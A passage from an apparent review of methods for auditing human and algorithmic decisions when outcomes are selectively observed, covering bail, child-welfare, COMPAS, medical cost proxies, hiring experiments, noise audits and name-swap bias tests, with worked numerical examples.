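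"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that following an algorithm's bail recommendations in New York City could have reduced crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The algorithm could make these gains while reducing racial disparities.

The judges struggled most with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk defendants charged with minor crimes and jailing low-risk defendants charged with serious ones. Strict judges drew the additional people they jailed from all levels of risk, instead of choosing the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would have released.

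An algorithm trained to imitate the judges also did better than the judges themselves. Judges are inconsistent from case to case, and a model of their usual behaviour leaves out much of that noise. The copying system in the invented benefit office gained nothing this way, because the officials there made the same mistake every time.

These gains are simulated, since no judge acted on the algorithm's advice. They also come from an algorithm that the researchers built for the study, whereas most courts that use risk scores have much simpler ones. The gains remained when Kleinberg and colleagues accounted for the possibility that judges were trying to keep employed or married defendants out of jail.

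### Cases that every human decides the same way

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) looks at cases on which human decision-makers agree, unlike contraction, which uses cases on which they disagree. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. Standard statistical corrections give extra weight to the few released defendants who resemble the detained ones, but in cases like these there may be no such defendants.

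De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest relying on the experts' judgment in these cases. They train a model to predict the human decision. When the predicted probability of the choice that would reveal the outcome is below 5%, they record the experts' prediction as if it were the outcome.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. The county learned whether a child was later removed from home only if a call worker had sent the case for investigation. An ordinary model, trained on the investigated cases, already gave low risk scores to most of the calls that workers confidently screened out, so adding the experts' labels changed little. In a partly artificial version of the data, the ordinary model made serious errors on those calls, which the researchers could detect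 only by testing it on data that included the experts' labels.

The method brings human judgement back into the benchmark in the cases where nobody can check it. That seems reasonable if call workers agree because a case is easy, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the audit will count their prejudiced decisions as correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it for later work.

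### Mistakes that no degree of strictness explains

A judge whose decisions look wrong might have good reasons that aren't in the data. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) returned to the New York records with a method by Ashesh Rambachan that allows for this. The method assumes that each judge predicts risk accurately from the file and whatever else the judge can see, then looks for decisions that contradict that assumption.

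Suppose a strict judge releases many local defendants with a history of missed hearings, and half of them miss court again. If this judge estimates risk correctly and jails everyone above some level of risk, that level must be at least 50%.

The same judge hears the cases of 100 out-of-state defendants and jails 40 of them. Of the 60 released, 6 miss court. A more lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and 12 miss court. Even if the other 10 would all have missed court too, the total would be 22 in 100. So if the first judge had released everyone, at most about 22 would have missed court. Six of those were in the group the judge did release, which leaves at most 16 of the 40 jailed, or 40%. A judge with a cut-off of at least 50% would not have jailed all 40, so this judge has misjudged somebody's risk.

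The argument holds regardless of how strict the judge is or what the judge saw in the courtroom. It fails if the judge has some other reason to treat out-of-state defendants more harshly, so the researcher must still decide which reasons to allow.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan found that at least 20% of the New York judges made systematic mistakes. An algorithm that took over only the decisions where those mistakes occurred would improve on the judges alone. If it took over every decision, whether it did better would depend on how a policymaker weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of missed hearings.

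Other researchers have applied similar bounds to fairness. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) compares the fairness of equally good models, using reoffending and credit as test cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies a "fairness-accuracy frontier". An algorithm is on the frontier if no alternative does better on one of three measures (accuracy for each of the two groups, and the gap between them) without doing worse on another. The frontier matters in American employment law, where an employer may have to give up a selection method if a less discriminatory one would serve equally well.

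An auditor can sometimes tell which of two algorithms is more accurate without the missing outcomes. Suppose that 100 loan applicants have the same recorded characteristics, and that a bank accepted 80 of them, of whom 60 repaid. An algorithm that accepts all 100 makes at most 40 mistakes, even if the 20 refused applicants would all have defaulted. One that refuses all 100 makes at least 60, because 60 applicants repaid.

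Liu and colleagues show how to test whether an algorithm would be on the frontier under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it would not, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This result applies when fairness means equal selection rates. For other measures of fairness, they have to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would behave alike whether or not the decider selected them, which is doubtful if judges notice things that are not in the file. Their October 2026 draft is entirely theoretical, and applications are yet to be added.

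### How a biased record can reverse the bias

Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that when outcomes are selectively recorded, an algorithm trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias rather than repeat it. Their main example is police searches, where officers learn whether somebody is carrying contraband only by searching them.

Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups carry contraband. Half of each group look nervous, which officers notice but don't write down. In both groups, 50% of nervous people and 10% of calm people carry contraband. Officers search people in group A only if they look nervous. They search everyone in group B because they are prejudiced against that group.

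| What an algorithm learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 50% | 30% |
| Whether officers search the person | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband, counting people not searched as carrying none | 25% | 30% |
| *True share carrying contraband* | *30%* | *30%* |

An algorithm trained only on the searches rates group B as safer, because officers searched so many innocent people in that group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The algorithm instead repeats the officers' bias if its developers train it to predict whom officers search, or if they count everyone who wasn't searched as innocent. Developers of hiring software often use the first method, and some medical researchers use the second.

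An audit that used only the recorded searches would miss the problem, because the algorithm's predictions of 50% for group A and 30% for group B exactly match the rates at which officers found contraband.

Bias reversal requires three things: selective labels, officers who apply a lower threshold for searching one group, and useful information that officers have but that is missing from the data. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the outcome of each search is recorded accurately, which rules out officers who plant evidence or ignore it. They compare an algorithm trained on biased searches with one trained on unbiased searches, without claiming that either is fair.

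Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, derives a different condition from a model based on résumé screening. In this model, an algorithm can remove human bias only if the past decisions were noisy enough. An inconsistent recruiter sometimes interviews a candidate whom a consistent one would always reject, which produces evidence that the usual rejection is a mistake. If a recruiter applies the same prejudice every time, the algorithm has no such evidence to learn from.

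### Arrest in place of crime

Even a complete record can track the wrong outcome. Courts usually want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but researchers can only count arrests or convictions. This was an issue in the 2016 dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica pointed to the tool's unequal error rates, while the tool's defenders pointed out that Black and white defendants with the same rating were rearrested at similar rates.

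Both descriptions were accurate, and such a conflict is arithmetically hard to avoid when the groups' rearrest rates differ. Suppose a tool flags 60% of future arrestees in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group are later arrested. In a group of 1,000 with 500 future arrestees, it flags 300 of them and 200 other people, so its false positive rate is 200 ÷ 500, or 40%. In a group of 1,000 with 400 future arrestees, it flags 240 of them and 160 other people, so its false positive rate is 160 ÷ 600, or 26.7%.

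Both sides used rearrest as their benchmark. There is good reason to distrust it for drug crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. For violent crime, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders. One explanation the paper considers is that police devote fewer resources to less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. An auditor who assumed that arrest records always miss a larger share of white offenders might therefore improve the benchmark for drug crimes and make it worse for robbery.

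Fogliato and colleagues' calculations, which use the label-error approach described earlier, show how little it takes to upset some of the COMPAS findings. They also show that one finding is sturdier than it looks. Among white defendants in ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was 23% and the false negative rate was 48%. Now add some white defendants who reoffended without being caught:

- The gap in false positive rates shrinks only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of these hidden reoffenders as high risk.
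- The gap in false negative rates shrinks only if it rated more than 52% of them as high risk.

However many white defendants reoffended without being arrested, at least one of the two gaps is as large as ProPublica's figures suggest, or larger. This assumes that the record for Black defendants is complete and that nobody was arrested for a crime they didn't commit. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces Fogliato and colleagues' bounds by computer, but warns that such calculations can give false reassurance if they start from unrealistic assumptions.

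Researchers still use the COMPAS record to judge whether decisions are correct. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), volunteers made parole decisions, and the researchers counted a refusal as correct if the dataset listed the person as a reoffender. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed hearings or broken parole conditions, outcomes that depend less on where the police patrol. These outcomes are also proxies, since a defendant may miss a hearing because the bus was late rather than because they fled.

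### Cost in place of need

In a widely cited 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that chose patients for extra medical help. It was supposed to find the people with the greatest need for care, but it predicted how much their care would cost instead.

Patients with the same need can have different costs if some have trouble getting treatment. Suppose two people are equally ill. One sees several specialists and has bills of $10,000, while the other can't get appointments and has bills of $6,000. Software that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the first patient ahead of the second, and an auditor who checks its predictions against the bills will find no errors. Obermeyer and colleagues found that using cost as the label had created racial disparities in access to help.

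An auditor can catch this by adding a second measure that is closer to the purpose, such as the number of chronic illnesses a patient has. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues against giving an algorithm all the available information, because extra information can make it better at predicting the bill and worse at predicting the illness. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* ask dataset builders to explain who chose each label and how, and to point out risky proxies.

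An audit that fixes one of these faults may leave the others in place. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to sort them.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example from criminal justice |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | the record differs from what it stands for | a crime that never leads to an arrest |
| Selective labels | the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome | the conduct of people whom judges jailed |
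| Unobservables | people have information that the software lacks | a defendant's behaviour in court |
| Intervention effects | the decision changes the outcome | supervision that prevents a new offence |
| Omitted payoffs | people have aims that the label leaves out | mercy towards the young |

Guerdan and colleagues also distinguish outcomes that the decision can affect from those it can't. A moderator's decision doesn't change whether a post is abusive, so the main worry is whether the label is accurate. A patient's recovery depends partly on the treatment, so more of the faults can arise. Guerdan and colleagues re-examined experiments on people who make decisions with AI and found that only a small fraction had considered any of these issues.

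### When the decision has other aims

Outcome data can be accurate and still be an incomplete test of a decision, as in sentencing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac of Virginia, where judges kept giving lenient sentences to young defendants with high risk scores after the state introduced the scores for felony cases. An audit based only on reoffending would count many of those sentences as mistakes. But the judges may have known that young people reoffend more and thought them less to blame.

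Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert people from prison, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The tool would therefore have failed an audit that counted only new crimes, even though it would have achieved the Virginia legislature's main aim in introducing it, which was to keep low-risk people out of prison.

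Even when risk is the only legitimate consideration, as in the New York bail study, two judges can make equally good forecasts and still disagree about how much risk justifies jail. An auditor can compare them fairly at the same release rate, as contraction does. This comparison shows which judge is better at choosing whom to release, but not how many people should be released.

### When the decision changed the event

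In 1995 Rich Caruana worked on a team developing software to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Tal (2023) retells the story in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*. Caruana's neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. A second program learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

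Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved lives. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have sent home patients with asthma, who needed that care.

The death counts were accurate, and a larger or more representative dataset would have contained the same pattern. According to Tal, the software predicted whether patients would die given the care they actually received, while the doctors needed to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care. An auditor who compared the predictions with the recorded deaths would have scored the software higher for its most dangerous rule.

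The same thing can happen in court. If a judge responds to a risk warning by releasing the defendant under close supervision, and the defendant returns to court, the record makes the warning look like a false alarm. But the warning may have been correct, and the supervision may be why the defendant returned.

Tal proposes defining the benchmark by the hypothetical situation the decision maker has in mind and reporting accuracy against that. This is right about the pneumonia case, but it gives the auditor more to decide, because "the same care" could mean no treatment, ordinary treatment or the best available, and patients may rank differently under each. Tal accepts that ideas of fairness affect this choice. For skin cancer, Tal suggests asking what diagnosis patients would receive if testing were equally reliable for Black and white patients, because Black patients in the US are typically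 diagnosed at a later stage. No hospital has records of that situation, so researchers must estimate what the diagnoses would be.

### How people and algorithms have compared

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found mixed evidence on whether algorithms predict better than people in criminal justice. The tools do have some predictive power. In one systematic review of six pretrial tools, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Few studies report whether predicted risks match actual rates, for example whether about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend.

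In laboratory experiments, volunteers read short descriptions of defendants and predict who will reoffend. They sometimes match the algorithm and sometimes do worse. In one experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, the volunteers did fairly well, but they learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges almost never learn. In other studies, volunteers who got no feedback were considerably less accurate. All these volunteers had an easier task than a judge, who has to pick out the relevant facts from police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments.

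Studies of real courts also disagree. The New York bail study favours the algorithm, and Rambachan's reanalysis favours it for some decisions, but an analysis of a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that a widely used risk score made more mistakes than the judges did. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies tested different tools, and a finding about one is poor evidence about the other. The New York researchers built a machine-learning model for their study, while the Dane County judges received a simple score based on nine factors.

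Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation, and found that some did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse also used extra information, but chose it badly. They were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

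## Experiments that follow up both the human's and the system's choices

A lender can estimate how many good borrowers it turns away by lending to a random sample of the applicants it refuses. Suppose it refuses 1,000 applicants, then lends to 100 of them chosen at random. If 60 repay, about 600 of the 1,000 would probably have repaid, give or take 100. Because the sample is random, the lender doesn't have to assume that refused applicants behave like accepted ones. It can also use the 100 loans to test any software that scores applications.

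Few people would accept a court that released defendants by lottery. Researchers can instead randomise something less drastic, such as whether the judge receives advice. This reveals less than the lender's lottery but can still show whether the advice reduces mistakes.

### The Dane County bail trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at an arrested person's first hearing whether to require cash bail or allow release on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyse a trial in which the judge received a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in randomly chosen hearings. The score rates the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, based on age and criminal history but not race or gender. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation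 for cash bail or a signature bond.

The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. They knew the recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not see it.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
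| Judge chose a signature bond, score recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, score recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and score both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| **All cases** | **943** | **948** |
| **Disagreements** | **284 (30.1%)** | **232 (24.5%)** |

Seeing the score made the judge agree with it more often, but the judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the score. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36%.

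### Measuring a difference without knowing either rate

Here cash bail is the "yes" decision. A false negative is a signature bond for somebody who goes on to commit a new crime, which the court can observe. A false positive is cash bail for somebody who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can count these directly, because of the selective labels problem. But they obey a simple equation:

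unnecessary cash bail = everyone who would have behaved on a signature bond − those who got a signature bond and behaved

The court can count the people who got a signature bond and behaved, but not all the people who would have behaved if given one. Random assignment makes this second number the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's false positives from the other's.

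In an invented trial with 1,000 cases in each group, let G be the unknown number who would have behaved.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved | 600 | 610 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | G − 600 | G − 610 |

The score prevents 10 false positives and 20 false negatives, or 30 mistakes in total. G could be anything from 610, the number who visibly behaved in one group, to 850, since 150 people in the other group visibly did not. The judge's total mistakes could therefore be anywhere from 160 to 400 without the score, and from 130 to 370 with it. Whatever G is, the difference is 30. (The published article prints this step with a sign reversed, though its final formula is correct.)

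Researchers can repeat the calculation for each racial group to see whether the score reduces the judge's mistakes in that group. They cannot use it to test for equalized odds, which requires comparing the judge's mistakes between groups, because G may differ between groups and so does not cancel.

The method also assumes that the score affects a defendant's conduct only through the judge's decision. This assumption might fail if the judge told defendants their scores and they behaved differently as a result. The method further assumes that the score in one case doesn't influence the judge's decision in another. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible, but the same judge decided cases with and without the score. If the judge learned to assess cases using the formula's criteria, decisions in the two groups would become more alike and the trial would understate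 the score's effect.

### What the judge did with the score

Seeing the score made no statistically significant difference to the judge's false positives, false negatives or total mistakes, either overall or separately for white, non-white, male and female defendants. The judge followed the recommendation more often, but there was no clear sign that the judge got better at deciding when to overrule it.

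Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the kinds of case in which the score would help. The best rule they found was to show it to the judge only when the risks of missing court and of a new crime were relatively high and the score also included a warning of violence. They estimated that this would prevent about one mistake in every 100 cases, compared with never showing the score.

### Why the score alone can only be bounded

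The formula never decided a case by itself. As in the benefit office, only the cases where the formula and the judge differed affect the comparison. Among those cases, the court learned how the defendant behaved only when the judge allowed a signature bond.

The first group in the trial contained 195 visible disagreements and 89 hidden ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the person committed a new crime in 49 of the 195 visible cases and did not in the other 146.

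| Disagreement | Cases | Extra false positives if the formula decided | Extra false negatives if the formula decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge allowed a signature bond | 195 | 146 | −49 |
| Judge required cash bail | 89 | −89 to 0 | 0 to 89 |
| **Total** | **284** | **57 to 146** | **−49 to 40** |

Even if all 89 people in the hidden cases would have behaved, the formula would still produce 57 more false positives than the judge. It could produce more or fewer false negatives. Overall, it would make between 8 and 186 more mistakes than the judge, and a difference of 8 in 943 cases could easily be due to chance.

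Random assignment helps narrow these ranges. When the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge required cash bail from 89 of 599 people without seeing the score, and from 70 of 613 after seeing it. Since the two groups are otherwise alike, researchers can use the group with fewer hidden outcomes to learn about both.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone would have produced substantially more false positives (unnecessary cash bail) than the judge, while the difference in false negatives (failures to prevent a new crime) was generally not significant. For non-white defendants, the formula would also have made significantly more total mistakes than the judge, even though race was not one of its inputs. The judge did better overall if unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a failure to prevent a new crime. With less weight on unnecessary bail,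 the comparison was inconclusive, and the formula was not clearly better at any weighting.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also reported this threshold for other kinds of misconduct. It was 1.63 for missed court dates and only 0.35 for new violent crimes. Only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent crime, so harsh recommendations had few such crimes to prevent.

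These results do not show that the judge was better at telling which defendants were risky. The formula recommended cash bail much more often, which would increase its false positives even if it ranked defendants well. The New York bail study compared judges and an algorithm at equal jailing rates, so its finding in favour of the algorithm is compatible with the Dane County result.

The method needs only a recommendation for each case, so researchers can use the same records to test systems that did not exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the score's inputs to Llama3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama3 was also harsher than the judge and produced substantially more false positives in every group they examined. But Llama3 is now an old model, and the researchers told it to require bail if the risks were "too high"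 without defining a threshold. A different model or a more precise instruction could give a different result.

### What the trial counted as correct

Ben-Michael and colleagues define the correct decision by how a person would behave on a signature bond. If the person would commit a new crime, cash bail is correct, and otherwise a signature bond is. This definition ignores what cash bail would achieve. Their earlier version describes a more detailed scheme with three kinds of defendant:

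- **preventable cases**, who would misbehave only if released;
- **risky cases**, who would misbehave whatever the judge decided;
- **safe cases**, who would behave whatever the judge decided.

The trial's measure counts cash bail as correct for both preventable and risky cases, although cash bail prevents nothing in a risky case. Separating the two would require knowing how the same person would behave under each decision, which researchers can infer only with stronger assumptions.

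Cash bail also doesn't always lead to jail, since some defendants pay it and go home. Some defendants with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration officials or another authority want them held. The analysis leaves out drug testing and monitoring, which the judge could also order. The court learns of new crimes mainly through arrests, so the benchmark has the same weakness as others based on arrest records.

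### Interviews for candidates whom screeners would reject

Employers can follow up an algorithm's choices more directly, because an unnecessary interview costs little. Cowgill ran such an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict which candidates would receive a job offer. About 40,000 people applied during the experiment, and the algorithm gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer.

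Half of these 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. Human screeners reviewed the rest as usual, along with everyone the algorithm had not approved. The company therefore interviewed both people whom only the screeners approved and people whom only the algorithm approved. Candidates and interviewers did not know about the experiment, and the personnel database recorded the automatic choices as if a screener had made them.

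Screeners chose about 50% of the algorithm's candidates for interview without any help. The coin flip raised the share to about 80%, and the remaining 20% withdrew. With roughly 400 candidates on each side of the coin flip, that means about 320 interviews instead of 200. Dividing the additional job offers by the 120 additional interviews gives the success rate of candidates whom the algorithm liked and the screeners would have rejected:

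success rate of algorithm-only candidates = additional offers ÷ additional interviews

The rate was 37%, so screeners would have turned away many people who could pass. Cowgill reports that these candidates were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Many came from groups that screeners tended to overlook, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. The calculation works because the company made an offer to everyone who passed. With a fixed number of jobs, interviewing one more person could have deprived another candidate of an offer.

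The interviewers who judged success were existing employees, not the screeners whom the algorithm replaced. Their verdicts were independent of the screeners' decisions in each case, but not of the algorithm, which was trained on earlier interviewers' verdicts and could have picked up any unjustified preferences those interviewers had. The 37% is strong evidence that the algorithm predicted interviewers' verdicts better than the screeners did, but weaker evidence that it found better engineers.

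Cowgill also measured how productive those hired were, using the number of lines of computer code they added and deleted each day. The algorithm's additional hires were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, a modest gain compared with the usual spread between employees. Colleagues reviewed the code for quality, and the company did not reward people for its length. This is a more independent test than the interviews, but a good programmer may write less code, and the test covers only people who had passed an interview.

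Keeping the algorithm's choices secret was important because screeners tended to defer to them. Screeners who did not know what the algorithm had chosen approved 60% of its candidates, not counting those who withdrew. When the company told screeners that the algorithm had approved a candidate, they agreed in 85% of cases. An auditor who told screeners what the algorithm had chosen and asked them to check it would have mistaken much of this deference for confirmation.

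### Interviews led by AI

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested software at a different stage of hiring, the interview. A recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters.

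The firm received 70,884 applications and randomised the 67,056 that were eligible, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The main comparison covers the 53,660 applicants who had no choice of interviewer.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | – | 18% more likely |
| Stayed at least one month | – | 17% more likely |

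In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire. The experiment therefore tested whether the AI could collect better information for human decisions. It cannot show how well the AI would choose on its own.

The offer rate is not an independent test of the interviews, because recruiters knew whether a person or the AI had conducted each one, and the only human-led interviews they reviewed were their own. They could have favoured their own interviews, though they gave AI-led interviews higher scores. They may also have been more lenient towards applicants they had not met, in which case the additional offers would reflect lower standards.

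Outcomes after the offers make leniency a less likely explanation. New employees had to pass further checks and complete training before they started, and the recruiters' opinion of the interview could not keep them in the job. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. If recruiters had merely lowered their standards, more of this group would probably have dropped out. A month is a short time, and retention does not measure performance, but in a revised version Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of those hired.

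Applicants' reports give some evidence about fairness that does not depend on the recruiters. In a survey, 5.98% of those with a human interviewer reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30% of those with the AI. But about 5% of applicants ended an AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and technical problems affected 7%. People in those groups could be worse off even if results improved on average. The firm had no role in the analysis, but after the study Jabarian became its unpaid chief AI economist.

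Refusals can cause more bias when researchers leave out the people who don't complete a test. In an experiment in *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. Those who did were probably more interested in the job than the rest, so comparing them with all applicants in the other group would mistake the effect of their motivation for an effect of the interview. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited avoids this.

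Outcomes outside the company can provide an even more independent test. *A Brave New World of Hiring* follows applicants' later careers and finds that an AI assessment predicted their success in employment much better than recruiters did. The recruiters being tested do not control those careers. Rejected applicants have careers too, so this design also reduces the selective labels problem. However, other employers may share the recruiters' prejudices, in which case a prejudiced forecast could come true.

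### When researchers cannot randomise

How much a trial can reveal depends on what researchers may ethically do to its participants. In Cowgill's trial, random assignment could give a candidate an interview but never take one away. In Dane County, the judge kept control of every case, so no defendant went free or faced bail by chance alone. As a result, researchers could not observe many outcomes. A hospital could not ethically send home randomly chosen pneumonia patients with asthma to find out how many would die, and a court could not release murder suspects to complete a count of its errors.

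Even randomising advice can be unethical if some people are bound to receive worse advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes this problem at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw an algorithm's score beside each application. Deliberately showing officers the lower of two possible scores would have disadvantaged some applicants. The researchers instead built two models that were about equally accurate overall, and randomly chose which model's score to show for each of 19,545 applications. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but neither was known to be worse.

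Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score. The officers may have been right to ignore arbitrary differences between the models, or they may have ignored useful information. Following up the applicants would not show which is true, because the university wanted a class that met several competing goals and had no agreed list of the people it should have admitted.

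## Tests that need no record of correct decisions

The university in the admissions experiment had no list of the applicants it should have admitted, but researchers could still learn whether a higher score changed the officers' decisions. Auditors can similarly find some mistakes without knowing the correct decision in a case, by looking for two decisions that cannot both be correct.

### Giving the same case to different people

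In a noise audit, several members of staff separately decide the same cases, and the organisation measures how much their answers differ. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected between expert judgements, and the median answer was 10%. Two of them then ran a noise audit at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims.

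Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. People can agree that a sentence shouldn't depend so heavily on which judge hears the case, even if they may never agree on the right sentence for the crime.

Courts rarely decide the same case twice, so researchers who study real decisions usually compare judges with similar caseloads. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) did this for American asylum claims, which clerks assign to officials at random. It analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from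 0% to 68%. CGRS's *Recent TRAC Reports Reinforce the Conclusion that Asylum Decision-Making Remains Arbitrary* (2017) reported similar disparities in newer data.

If the two Miami judges had comparable cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them (88% minus 5%), so at least one judge would have been wrong at least 41.5% of the time. The grant rates cannot show whether the first judge was too strict, the second too lenient, or both. Even with equal grant rates, two judges who each grant half of their claims might disagree about every one. Only a noise audit, in which both judges read the same files, would reveal this.

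Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more independent appeals, but not quotas, which could equalise judges' grant rates without making any decision more accurate. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, who analysed the study's policy implications, also warned against drastic responses.

Noise audits miss any mistake that everyone makes. The officials in the invented benefit office all refused the same 100 deserving people, so a noise audit there would find nothing wrong. Noise audits are also a poor way to compare people with software, because a program that always gives the same answer to the same file has no noise. Suppose the right premium for a policy is $1,000 and two underwriters quote $800 and $1,200. Software that quotes $1,300 every time would look better in a noise audit, although it is further from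 the right price than either underwriter.

### Changing only a name

An auditor can test for bias by changing only a detail in the file that should not matter, such as a person's name. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant this way in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. The assistant uses the language model GPT-4.1 to check whether a debt collector's claim meets the legal requirements.

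Worledge and colleagues worked with a Los Angeles court that has about four minutes of staff time for each case. They examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. They therefore had three law students label each case separately, and used the majority answer on each requirement as their benchmark instead of the court's decisions.

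For the bias test, the researchers replaced the defendant's name throughout each file with one common among Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people. They used a female and a male version for each group and ran each of 155 cases eight times. The assistant's average accuracy differed between groups by at most 0.76 percentage points, and statistical tests indicated that any real difference was smaller than two points.

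This test still used the law students' labels because it compared accuracy. An auditor without labels could count how often a new name changes the assistant's answer, and might find problems that average accuracy doesn't reveal. Suppose the assistant decides one case correctly and another wrongly when the defendants have white-sounding names, and does the reverse when they have Black-sounding names. Its accuracy is 50% either way, but changing the names changed both answers. The auditor would also have to run some files twice unchanged, since language models sometimes vary their answers by chance.

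If a name is legally irrelevant and changing it reverses the assistant's answer, one of the two answers must be wrong. But an assistant that overlooks an expired debt under all eight names would pass this test. Worledge and colleagues changed only names, and they point out that addresses and spending patterns might also introduce bias. They also tested the assistant alone, so the results do not show whether people who use it treat defendants equally.

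### Using matched applicants to correct the labels

Researchers have long used matched applications to measure discrimination by employers. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025) reused data from one such experiment, in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The researchers gave the applicants comparable skills and experience but different ages, so the callback rates should have been the same. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

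Sariola and colleagues trained software to imitate the employers, then tested a common way of making such software fairer. They removed from the training data randomly chosen older applicants whom employers had rejected, until both age groups had the same callback rate. To judge the result, they subtracted the older group's false positive rate from the younger group's, counting a callback as a positive. A difference above zero means the software favours younger applicants.

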